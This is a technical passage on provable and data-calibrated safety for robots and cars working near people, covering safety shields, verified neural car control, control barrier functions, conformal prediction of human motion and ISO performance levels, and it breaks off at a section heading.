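A robot can be safe despite poor forecasts if something else limits the harm they cause. In Bouzidi and colleagues' experiment, the contingency planner with simple motion rules collided in two scenes, while the other planner collided in six even with a perfect forecast. In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, the robot that ignored people was tolerable in such a small space largely because it never moved faster than 0.3 metres per second. A safety shield limits harm further by using stops that have been checked.

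Limits of this kind still depend on assumptions about people, but weaker ones. A limit on how fast a hand can move applies whether the worker wants the tray or the screwdriver. Familiarity with the robot is also more likely to change what she reaches for than how fast she can reach. But if familiarity gets her into the habit of leaning on the arm, it could undermine the shield's assumption that she won't actively move into a contact that hurts her.

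Limiting harm without good forecasts also reduces performance. The contingency planner's overall driving score was 0.748 with simple motion rules and 0.881 with a perfect forecast. At the bench, the loss is mostly time, which a factory may accept.

A car may have to drive impractically slowly to guard against everything a pedestrian could do. At 50 kilometres per hour, braking at 7 metres per second squared, it takes 2 seconds and about 14 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. A pedestrian standing 1 metre from the lane can walk into it in about 0.7 seconds. To be sure of stopping before she gets there, the car would have to pass her at about 17 kilometres per hour or less. It would have to slow down like this for everyone standing at a kerb, although nearly all of them will stay where they are. Cars that drive at normal city speeds therefore rely on a forecast that people will usually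 wait, and their safety depends partly on how often that forecast is wrong.

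## Limiting harm without trusting the prediction

A light robot arm can stop in a fraction of a second, so engineers can check its motion against everything a nearby worker could physically do in that time, without predicting what the worker will do. This approach is impractical for a car, which would have to slow to a crawl for every pedestrian who might step into the road.

Thumm and colleagues built their safety shield, SARA shield, for this purpose. *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* accepted the work for publication in 2026. The proof makes no assumptions about the program that plans the arm's motion, so the planner can be a neural network. A bad plan wastes time but does not injure anyone, as long as the proof's other assumptions hold.

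### Checking one step

At every control step, the shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the next piece of planned motion. The arm carries out that piece only if it can't hit the worker before it stops. Otherwise, it continues the last motion that passed this check. In the live experiments, the control program ran about 167 times a second, so each piece lasted 6 milliseconds. The arm brakes along its planned path, so it can later resume the task from where it stopped.

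The shield represents links and body parts as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because the distance between two capsules is quick to compute. The full check, including the contact limits described below, took 0.4 milliseconds on average.

The shield divides the whole motion, including the braking, into short intervals. For each interval, it compares the space the arm will occupy with the space the worker could reach. This is less restrictive than a single check over the whole motion because the worker's reachable set starts small and grows with time, so the arm may pass through a place that she could reach only after the arm has left it.

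### An example at 2 metres per second

The speed limit for the worker comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far from a machine to place safeguards, given how fast people approach it. The 2024 experiments used 1.6 metres per second, and the 2026 pipeline of Thumm and colleagues uses 2.

Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker's hand at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds to stop. By the time it is at rest, the region for each part of her body has grown by

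2 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.6 m

in every direction. If the arm brakes steadily, it travels another 0.15 metres. It may therefore continue only if the gap between them is more than 0.75 metres, ignoring the 6-millisecond step itself. Measurement adds to this. If the latest position of her hand is 50 milliseconds old, the shield has to allow another 10 centimetres.

At half the speed and with the same braking force, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and travels only 4 centimetres. The gap it needs shrinks to 0.34 metres, so it can keep working at distances where a faster arm would have to stop.

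### Why the guarantee does not run out

The proof covers any length of time, although each check looks only a fraction of a second ahead. It shows by induction that, at the start of every step, the arm has a motion available that the shield has approved and that ends in a standstill.

The claim is true at the beginning because the arm starts at rest and can stay there. Suppose it is true at some step. If the new motion passes the check, the arm carries out the first 6 milliseconds of it, and the rest is an approved braking manoeuvre. If the new motion fails, the arm carries out the next 6 milliseconds of the old one, and the rest is still an approved braking manoeuvre. In both cases the claim is true at the next step, so it is true at every step.

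The shield's earlier approval is still valid although the worker has since moved, because the check covered every position she could reach before the arm stopped.

This argument depends on a state in which the robot can safely remain forever, which for an arm bolted to a bench is standing still. The specification treats contact with a stationary arm as safe, so it doesn't cover a worker who trips and falls against the gripper. Thumm and colleagues want to extend the framework to humanoid robots, for which standing still is harder to guarantee because a robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

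The induction also holds only if every measurement is as accurate as the assumptions state. If the camera fails to detect the worker's arm, the shield can approve a motion that would hit it.

### Allowing gentle contact

A shield that forbids all contact has to stop the robot arm even when any contact would be harmless. SARA shield therefore also approves a motion if any possible contact would have too little energy to injure the person. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also treats energy as fundamental to assessing the safety of industrial robots that work with people.

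The energy limit has to hold before contact, because a robot that reacts only after detecting a collision is too late to reduce the first peak in force. The acceptable energy depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that hits it, and whether the body part can move away. A hand on a table can be crushed because the robot can't push it aside as it would in free space. In tests of sharp tools, the impact speed that caused critical skin injuries was 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move.

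The shield therefore works out whether the arm could clamp the worker against the table, a wall or another part of the arm. It rules clamping out in any of these cases:

- the worker's reachable set does not touch both surfaces;
- the gap between the surfaces stays wider than the body part;
- every point of the robot link is moving away from the other surface.

The check has to cover the whole link, not just its nearest point, because one end of a rotating link can move away from the table while the other comes down on it. Two hands on top of each other could be trapped in a gap too wide to trap one, so the shield treats body parts that might touch as a single thicker part and gives it the lowest of their energy limits.

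For a tool with an edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the worker's hand is free and 0.02 joules if the tool could clamp it. In one experiment, the arm's effective mass at the point of contact was 4.26 kilograms. At that mass, these limits correspond to about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. For blunt contact with the face, the limit is 0.11 joules, which corresponds to about 0.23 metres per second at the same mass.

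Contact below 0.25 metres per second can also exceed these limits, although a simpler rule in the draft of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 treats it as safe. At that speed, an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms carries 0.13 joules, more than the limit for the face and over six times the limit for clamping a hand with an edge.

The energy limits are less certain than the mathematics that uses them. The limits allow a wedge-shaped tool to hit a free hand with 2 joules, but a blunt part with only 0.49. This seems backwards because the numbers come from different sources. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, which is cautious and largely concerns pain. The wedge limit comes from a study of skin injuries that used animal dew claws, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves similarly. If human skin is more fragile, the proof about the arm's energy remains correct, but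 the contact may still injure someone.

Allowing contact also requires assuming that the worker doesn't move into a painful collision. The energy calculation uses only the arm's speed. If the arm moves at 0.4 metres per second and she swings her hand towards it at 1.6, they meet at 2 metres per second, and the energy is 25 times what the shield calculated. The version that forbids contact doesn't need this assumption, because the arm is stationary by the time she can reach it.

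### Testing the energy limits

The team tested clamping by driving the arm into a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tried four tool shapes and five body parts, with five measurements for each combination, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For these tests they entered the position of the body part by hand, so they did not test how well a camera would have found it.

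To test free contact, the team had the arm hit a pendulum at a range of speeds and calculated the collision energy from how high the pendulum swung. They used pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, which cover the typical effective mass of a forearm or a whole arm. The pendulum never received more energy than the limit.

This is good evidence that the arm would not pass too much energy to a person. It is a weaker check of the arm's own energy, because a pendulum can receive less energy than the arm had. At higher speeds, the readings were well below the limits. Thumm and colleagues suggest that the collisions may not have been perfectly elastic, in which case some of the energy went elsewhere.

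The shield limits only the impact, which the standard counts as the first half-second of contact. If the arm then keeps pressing on a trapped hand, something else has to release it. In the experiments, a force sensor on the end of the arm triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds, but the proof does not cover that part of the system.

### The cost of caution

Critics usually object that worst-case limits leave robots idle, which is largely true of older methods. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at the bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated how much of its own work a robot arm would have completed under various safety rules, compared with an arm that ignored people. The table gives the results for a blunt tool, and the last column shows whether each rule is provably safe under SARA shield's assumptions.

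| Safety rule | Work completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 metres per second if anyone is within 0.73 metres | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | No |
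| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed zone does so badly partly because the tasks kept people inside it nearly all the time. In a factory where someone visits the robot once an hour, it would waste very little time. In close work, however, most of the lost time comes from crude rules rather than from planning for the worst case. Allowing gentle contact and distinguishing clamping from free contact recovered most of that time.

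The arm was stationary during the recordings, so participants had no reason to avoid it or be startled by it. In a later trial with a moving arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the unshielded motion and the rule of stopping at the last moment completed 55.9%. These figures are close to the simulated results.

A learned model can reduce the time a robot loses to safety slowdowns without being part of the safety argument. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, leave the robot's existing safety system in place and train a network to predict how much that system will slow the robot down. The network's inputs are the positions of the robot and the person, and where each is heading. The robot next picks the box with the smallest predicted slowdown.

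This method learns from recordings of the robot at work, so it doesn't need the details of the safety functions, which manufacturers often hide. Faroni and colleagues report significantly shorter cycle times in a packing task. If the network is wrong, the robot picks an inconvenient box and the safety system slows it down as usual.

### When people move faster than the limit

People can exceed 2 metres per second, for example by flinging out an arm to break a fall. The 2026 evaluation removed such movements from its test data. In the hand recordings that Busellato and colleagues collected to train their predictor, the average speed was 0.17 metres per second, but the highest was 7.4.

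That maximum is probably not a real movement. The recordings have 30 positions per second, so 7.4 metres per second is a jump of 25 centimetres between consecutive positions, which a single tracking error could produce. The highest recorded acceleration, about 26 times that of gravity, also suggests tracking errors. A shield still has to act on the positions it receives, and it can't always distinguish a fast hand movement from a tracking error.

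In the earlier example, a hand moving at 3 metres per second would travel 0.9 metres while the arm stopped, 0.3 metres beyond the edge of its region. The hand and arm would collide only if the arm were in that extra space. The shield also receives new measurements while the hand is moving, so it can start braking before the hand arrives. A brief burst of speed therefore reduces the margin but doesn't necessarily cause a collision. If they do collide, the energy limits may not protect the worker, because the shield enforces them only where it calculates that contact is possible.

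Raising the assumed speed makes such cases rarer, but the robot loses more working time. At 7.4 metres per second, each region would grow by 2.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, and the arm would have to stop whenever anyone came within about that distance. The figure of 2 metres per second is best understood as a convention that balances the frequency of such cases against lost working time, since it is not an anatomical limit. Another option is to replace the speed limit with learned prediction sets, as the 2026 pipeline does.

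### A proof for a car on a motorway

SARA shield repeats its calculations at every step, using the current positions of the worker and the arm. Engineers can also prove a rule once, in symbols, for all positions and speeds. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives such a proof for a car that a neural network controls on a single motorway lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion.

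Their theorem has the form

safe start → [(other driver; controller; motion)*] no collision.

The part in round brackets is a small program in which the other driver chooses an acceleration, the controller chooses one for the car, and both cars move according to the laws of motion. The star means that this can repeat any number of times, so the theorem covers a journey of any length. The square brackets mean that the statement after them is true however the program runs.

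The proof depends on a condition that the controller has to check before each action. Suppose the car is behind another one. Let v be its speed and w the speed of the car ahead. Let b be the braking the car can always achieve, B the hardest braking of the car ahead, L the length of a car, and T the longest time between two decisions. If the car will still be moving after T seconds, it may hold its speed or accelerate at a rate a only if

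gap > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2).

Here the gap is the distance between the same point on each car. The term v²/(2b) is the car's own stopping distance, and w²/(2B) is that of the car ahead. The last term is the extra distance the car needs if it starts braking only at its next decision.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, T = 1 second and L = 5 metres. Holding the current speed requires a gap of about 69 metres, and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires 82 metres. Braking immediately requires only 39 metres, because the last term disappears. If the gap is 60 metres, the car has to brake.

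The condition works like the approved stop in SARA shield. The car, like the arm, can keep moving as long as it can still stop safely, which here means stopping behind the car ahead. Whenever the controller obeys the condition, braking will still be enough to avoid a collision at the next decision, and the proof continues by induction.

The theorem assumes little about the other driver, who may brake or accelerate at any moment, even for no reason. But the driver must stay in the lane, never reverse, and keep within the model's limits on speed, braking and acceleration. The proof does not cover pedestrians or a driver who cuts in from another lane with a gap of 20 metres.

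Separate theorems also cover a car ahead and a car behind. Avoiding a car behind means accelerating. With one car ahead and another behind, the two rules could require opposite actions, and neither theorem determines which to take.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a network in a driving simulator to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. A verifier compared the network with the condition and found almost 15,000 input regions in which the network chose a forbidden action. The network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 trials where the car ahead braked hard. It never crashed when a monitor replaced forbidden actions with braking, or when a shield chose the permitted action that the network ranked highest.

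The network drove badly because cars in the training simulator rarely brake hard. The team trained a second network with frequent emergency braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 trials. The verifier still found about 11,000 regions of forbidden actions. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard.

The project also shows how a proof can fail to match the machine. The original networks for this problem used a setting in which "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car is driving at 10 and its target is 20, "brake" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In some simulations, the car crashed even when it braked as the theorem requires, because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse. These crashes disappeared with finer steps.

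### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows a robot gradually as it approaches a person. It is a number h that engineers calculate from the robot's state x, chosen so that h is zero or negative when the situation is safe. The robot may use a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≤ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

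To keep the robot at least a distance d_min from a hand, engineers can set h = d_min − d, where d is the current distance. With α(h) = kh, the condition means that the distance may shrink no faster than k(d − d_min). For d_min = 0.2 metres and k = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.3 metres away. At 0.2 metres it may not come any closer. At each moment, a small optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the planner's original command.

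If the robot starts at a safe distance and always obeys the condition, it provably stays at a safe distance, provided that a permitted command always exists. None exists if a hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat. The condition also depends only on the present moment, so the robot may react late to a fast hand.

Busellato and colleagues address the delay by applying the rule along their network's forecast of the hand's position over the next second. For each future time τ, they use

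h = d_min + γσ(τ) − d(τ),

where σ is the forecast's uncertainty along the line between the robot and the hand, and γ sets how much weight it has. The extra margin γσ(τ) never exceeds d_min, so the robot keeps at most twice the minimum distance.

A command that satisfies the conditions for both the current position and the forecast may not exist. The optimisation program can therefore break either condition in return for a penalty, which is slightly lower for the forecast condition when the forecast is uncertain. As a result, the program always finds a command, but the theorem no longer guarantees the minimum distance. In experiments with a wooden hand that moved at up to 1 metre per second, and with a human operator, the team reports that the robot came too close significantly less often than with earlier control barrier functions. This is useful evidence of performance, but it does not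 prove that the robot will always keep the minimum distance.

How well the wider margin protects the hand depends on the forecast. As Busellato and colleagues calculate it, σ behaves like a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution and γ is 1, the hand will be closer than the margin allows for in about 16% of cases. A larger γ reduces this share if the network estimates its uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one second ahead, intervals meant to contain the hand 99% of the time contained it 97.6% of the time, so they missed it more than twice as often as intended.

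## Prediction sets calibrated on data

The intervals from Busellato and colleagues' network were too narrow, so they missed the hand too often. Engineers can correct this by measuring the network's errors on recordings not used to train it, then using those errors to set the size of each prediction set. The standard method is conformal prediction. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in robotics.

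### From recorded errors to a region

Suppose the engineers at the bench have trained a network to predict the worker's wrist position 0.4 seconds ahead, and have kept back 99 recorded movements. They run the network on each of these and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position. This distance is the movement's score. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and, for a permitted miss rate ε, take the score of rank

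⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and ε = 5%, the rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 12 centimetres, they draw a sphere with a radius of 12 centimetres around every new forecast. Each sphere then contains the wrist with a probability of at least 95%.

This follows from ranking the new movement's score together with the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 movements are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In that case, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score, and the wrist is inside the sphere. If ties never occur, the coverage is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1), which is 96% here.

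This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the network. A program that always predicts that the wrist is at the centre of the bench would get the same 95% coverage, but its spheres might have a radius of 60 centimetres. A better network makes the spheres smaller.

The argument depends on exchangeability, so the engineers can't calibrate on the training recordings. The network has adjusted to those, and its errors on them are unusually small. The method is called split conformal prediction because the engineers split the recordings into a training set and a calibration set. A variant, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both purposes, but it requires training a new network for every possible answer, which is rarely practical.

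Very small miss rates require a lot of calibration data. The rank can't be larger than n, so n must be at least (1 − ε)/ε. That is 19 cases for ε = 5%, but 9,999 for the 0.01% used at the bench. With exactly 9,999 cases, the rank is also 9,999, so the largest error in the calibration set determines the size of every sphere, even if that error came from faulty tracking. With 9,998 cases, the only region with a guarantee is all of space.

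A few minutes of video does not provide 9,999 independent cases. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second records that many overlapping stretches of movement in under seven minutes, but neighbouring stretches are nearly identical, and all of them show the same person.

### Coverage on average and coverage for this person now

The 95% coverage target is an average over both new movements and possible calibration sets. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that has to reach two places whose positions it can only estimate from noisy sensors. They repeated the procedure 500 times for each of three calibration set sizes, with new calibration data each time. Coverage was between 94.7% and 96.3%.

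A factory calibrates once and then uses the result for months, so the quality of that one calibration set matters. The survey gives the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets. With 99 cases and a target miss rate of 5%, about one set in 40 gives a true miss rate above 10%. With 9,999 cases and a target of 0.01%, the true miss rate has a 14% chance of being more than double the target. To be 99% sure that the spheres miss at most once in 10,000 times, the engineers would need about 46,000 independent cases.

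The average over movements can also hide large differences. Suppose nine movements in ten are routine and the spheres cover 99% of them, while one in ten is a sudden lunge and the spheres cover only 59% of those. Overall coverage is then

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%,

exactly as promised. But a worker who is lunging at this moment has only a 59% chance of being inside her sphere.

A person near the robot needs conditional coverage, which is coverage given what the robot has just observed, whereas marginal coverage is an average over all observations. According to Lindemann and colleagues' survey, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Here the inputs are past movements, which vary continuously, so the engineers never have a set of recorded errors for exactly the movement that the camera has just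 seen.

One option is to group movements by type, such as reaching and screwing, and calibrate each group separately. This guarantees coverage within each group, but at a miss rate of 0.01% every group needs its own 9,999 cases. Another option is to divide each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty before ranking the errors. If the resulting threshold is 3, a forecast with an estimated uncertainty of 2 centimetres gets a radius of 6 centimetres, and one with 10 centimetres gets 30. Thumm and colleagues scale their spheres in this way. The guarantee is still an average, but the misses are spread more evenly if the network estimates higher uncertainty for difficult forecasts, which it can't do for a lunge that comes without warning.

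### One moment and a whole movement

A robot usually needs a guarantee that covers more than a single joint at a single moment. The bench network predicts 13 joints at 10 future frames, which makes 130 spheres. If each sphere misses its joint with a probability of at most 0.01%, the probability that at least one misses is at most 130 × 0.01% = 1.3%, so the guarantee for the whole forecast is only 98.7%. Adding the probabilities is called a union bound, and it is valid however the misses are related.

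To guarantee 99.99% coverage for all 130 spheres together, the engineers could divide the permitted miss rate by 130, but they would then need about 1.3 million calibration cases. They would need only 9,999 if they gave each movement a single score, the largest of its 130 scaled errors, and calibrated that. However, one threshold would then apply to every joint and frame, so a joint that is hard to predict would make the spheres larger for all the others.

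### A planner among pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses these regions to guide a robot between walking people. The robot should keep a distance d from everyone throughout a run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The predictor is a recurrent network that accounts for how neighbouring pedestrians affect each other. Before the run, the method calculates a radius C for each combination of the time a forecast is made and the time it is for. The score is the largest error among the pedestrians present, so the regions cover all of them at once.

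The robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with new forecasts. Every planned position has to satisfy

distance to the forecast position ≥ d + C.

For example, if d is 0.5 metres and C is 0.8 metres, the robot plans to stay at least 1.3 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. If she is within 0.8 metres of that position, the robot is at least 0.5 metres from her.

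Each region has a miss rate of δ/T, which is 0.25% for δ = 5% and T = 20. By the union bound, all T one-step forecasts in the run are then within their regions with a probability of at least 95%. The proof needs only the one-step forecasts because the robot replans after every step. The regions further ahead still make the robot less likely to reach a position from which no safe step exists.

The theorem assumes that a path satisfying the constraints exists at every step. In a dense crowd, the regions may fill all the space in front of the robot, leaving no such path. SARA shield always has an approved stop available, but this planner's proof doesn't provide an equivalent. The theorem also assumes that the robot's movements don't change how the pedestrians walk. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively.

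In the paper's first experiment, a simulated robot avoided three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second. With 2,000 calibration runs, the rank formula selected the 1,996th smallest score. The regions drawn at the start contained all three pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, although the guarantee was 95%. Much of this excess probably comes from the union bound, which counts every miss separately even though a pedestrian who is outside her region at one step is likely to be outside it at the next. Replanning at every step reduced the quantity the planner minimises, which increases with speed, from an average of 414 to 367.

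In the second experiment, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It came too close to someone in one of 100 runs. The paper describes this as confirming the theorem, but the experiment departed from the theorem's conditions in several ways:

- a run had 60 steps, but calibration data were limited, so the team divided the 5% by 30, which guarantees only 90% over the whole run;
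- for each forecast length, they used the smallest of the radii calculated at different times;
- they allowed the planner to relax the distance requirement, so that it could always find a path.

The test result is therefore encouraging, but it does not confirm the theorem. The pedestrians' paths in both experiments were also generated beforehand, so the assumption that the robot doesn't affect pedestrians was true by design.

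### Updating the regions while the robot runs

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, avoid the need for exchangeability. Their robot collects its calibration data as it goes. After each step it checks whether the person was inside the region, and adjusts the miss rate ε_t that it uses to calculate the next one:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t).

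ε is the target miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers ε_t by 0.0095, which makes the next region larger. Each success raises ε_t by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

Adding up these adjustments over T steps gives

average miss rate = ε + (ε_0 − ε_T)/(γT).

If ε_t falls to zero or below, the region becomes the whole space. The next step then can't be a miss, so ε_t rises and never falls below −γ. The average miss rate is therefore at most ε + (ε_0 + γ)/(γT). If ε_0 is also 5%, this bound is 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000, and it approaches 5% as T grows. This bound holds however people behave, including when they respond to the robot.

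The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. A program that drew a region covering the whole room at 19 steps out of 20 and a single point at the twentieth would also have 95% coverage. In practice, misses tend to cluster when someone starts to behave differently, because the program enlarges its regions only after a miss. With the numbers above, starting from ε_t = 5%, it could take six misses in a row before the region becomes the whole of space. At 25 frames a second, six misses take 0.24 seconds, in which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 48 centimetres.

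The robot can't check a forecast for 0.4 seconds ahead until 0.4 seconds have passed, so it has to adjust the region using an earlier forecast. The theorem covers only forecasts one step ahead. Dixit and colleagues call the regions for longer forecasts a good measure of the error, but they don't prove it. They tested the method on a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, which moves fast but, unlike a person, doesn't react to the drone.

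### When the robot changes how people move

The engineers had calibrated the spheres beside a slow arm, so exchangeability no longer held when the factory doubled the arm's speed and the workers began to pull back. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman, Lindemann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing the robot's behaviour gradually.

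Their robot works in rounds. During a round it carries out the same plan many times, and the team uses the recorded movements to calculate a calibrated radius q. This radius is valid for the current plan, but people may respond differently to the next one. The next radius therefore has to be at least

q + β × (change in the robot's commands),

where β limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the commands.

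This is circular, because the next plan depends on the next radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. A quicker one is to assume a limit L on how much the plan changes for each metre of change in the radius. Let κ = βL, and let r be the current radius. If q is smaller than r and κ is less than 1, the next radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the robot starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres, the recordings give q = 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.5. The next radius is (0.8 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1.2 metres. The robot collects new data at 1.2 metres before reducing the radius any further, because people might behave differently once it comes closer.

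The first radius must already be safe, and could come from a worst-case speed limit. For each later round in the experiments, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence over the data collected that the robot keeps its distance with a probability of at least 90%. That confidence applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the permitted 5% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that every round will be safe.

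In one simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car at up to 1 metre per second, and the predictor did not account for this reaction. With the new method, the prediction regions settled at a radius of about 0.78 metres and contained the pedestrian's whole path at least 90% of the time, which was the target. When the team recalibrated after each round but left out the allowance for changed behaviour, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the plan stopped changing. When they used only the initial calibration data, the radius was about 0.54 metres and coverage fell almost to zero. The car performed better with these smaller regions, so engineers who looked only at its performance would have preferred them.

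A second simulation had one drone flying among five others. With κ = 0.6, the radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. But no collisions occurred under any of the methods tested, including ordinary conformal prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour. The radius settled in this simulation, but their proof that it settles doesn't apply here because it requires κ to be below one third.

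β is the hardest part of the method to apply to people. When the arm gets slightly faster, a worker who would have completed her reach may pull back instead, leaving her hand half a metre from where it would have been. No moderate value of β allows for such a large response to such a small change. Differences also compound over time. If each step can enlarge a difference by 5%, 50 steps can make it about 11 times as large. Engineers can estimate β from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate. Neither simulation involved real people.

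The gradual approach is sensible even without a reliable value of β. The factory could have raised the arm's speed in small steps, enlarged the spheres each time, and reduced them again only after recording how workers responded. Huang and colleagues' (2025) earlier method for robots in crowds also alternates between planning and calibration. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, that method provides a guarantee only once the process converges, which may never happen.

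### Calibration in a latent space

Some body-motion predictors forecast joint positions indirectly. The network in *Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting via Invertible Networks* (2025) converts each pose into a list of abstract numbers, called a latent representation, and forecasts a probability distribution over future lists. The conversion is invertible, so the network can turn each list back into the pose it came from.

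Ma, Li and Liang (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the latent numbers using a copula, a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together. According to Thumm and colleagues, the target coverage was 95%, but the measured coverage of the actual poses on Human3.6M was only 79.3%, so the person was outside the region about four times as often as intended.

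Thumm and colleagues cite this as evidence that a guarantee in latent space does not carry over to the physical space in which collisions happen. In principle, converting the whole region with an exactly invertible function preserves coverage, because the true pose is in the converted region whenever its latent numbers are in the original one. But the converted region can have a complicated shape, and a robot needs simple shapes measured in metres. A latent error of 0.1 might move the wrist by 2 centimetres in one pose and by 20 in another, so no single radius in metres corresponds to it. If engineers replace the converted region with a simpler one that doesn't enclose it, they lose coverage.

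Engineers can remove the conversion as a source of error by calibrating on distances between predicted and true joint positions. This requires no change to the network, because the rank formula works for any score. The 79.3% coverage alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall Ma and colleagues could have avoided this way, since differences between the people in the calibration and test recordings also reduce coverage.

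## From a prediction set to a failure rate per hour

Coverage for prediction sets is stated per forecast, but engineers who certify machinery count dangerous failures per hour. At 25 forecasts a second, a sphere that misses the worker's wrist once in 10,000 forecasts misses it about nine times an hour. Nearly all of those misses are harmless because the robot arm is not near the wrist. To certify the arm, the engineers have to show how rarely a miss leads to a contact that the shield has not predicted.

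### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. The standard's fourth edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), assigns these parts one of five performance levels according to how often they fail dangerously. That edition is still current, and a draft of the companion standard on validation (ISO, 2026) builds on it. The failure-rate bands below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

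| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH_D) |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The upper limit of level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours. A company with 1,000 arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, could expect up to two dangerous failures a year. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), the 2023 edition of the standard shortens the symbol for this rate to PFH and calls it an average frequency instead of a probability, with no technical change.

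For industrial robots, a more specific standard, ISO 10218, takes precedence. Its 2011 edition required level d together with category 3, an architecture in which no single fault disables the safety function. A new edition replaced it in February 2025. (Thumm and colleagues cite a 2021 edition for their target, but the text ISO (2021) circulated was a draft.) IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new edition gives each safety function its own default level, which designers may change after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is still level d for a protective stop, the function that matters at the bench. The European Union recognised the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026.

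According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), the robot's built-in safety functions can now reach level d without category 3, but only with a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A member of the standards committee explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that, after years of debate, the committee settled on a limit that a single channel can meet if its parts run for an average of 62 years before failing dangerously and its self-tests detect 90% of dangerous faults.

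Very weak robots need only level b. Their moving parts must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, and their design must prevent them from exceeding 250 millimetres per second or 50 newtons. Predictions are of little use at such low speeds.

Engineers usually calculate the hourly failure rate from the reliability of parts such as relays and valves. But a neural network can produce a wrong forecast even when every part of the computer works. DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. In their 2026 pipeline, Thumm and colleagues try to include wrong forecasts in the same hourly rate.

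### From two images to 130 spheres

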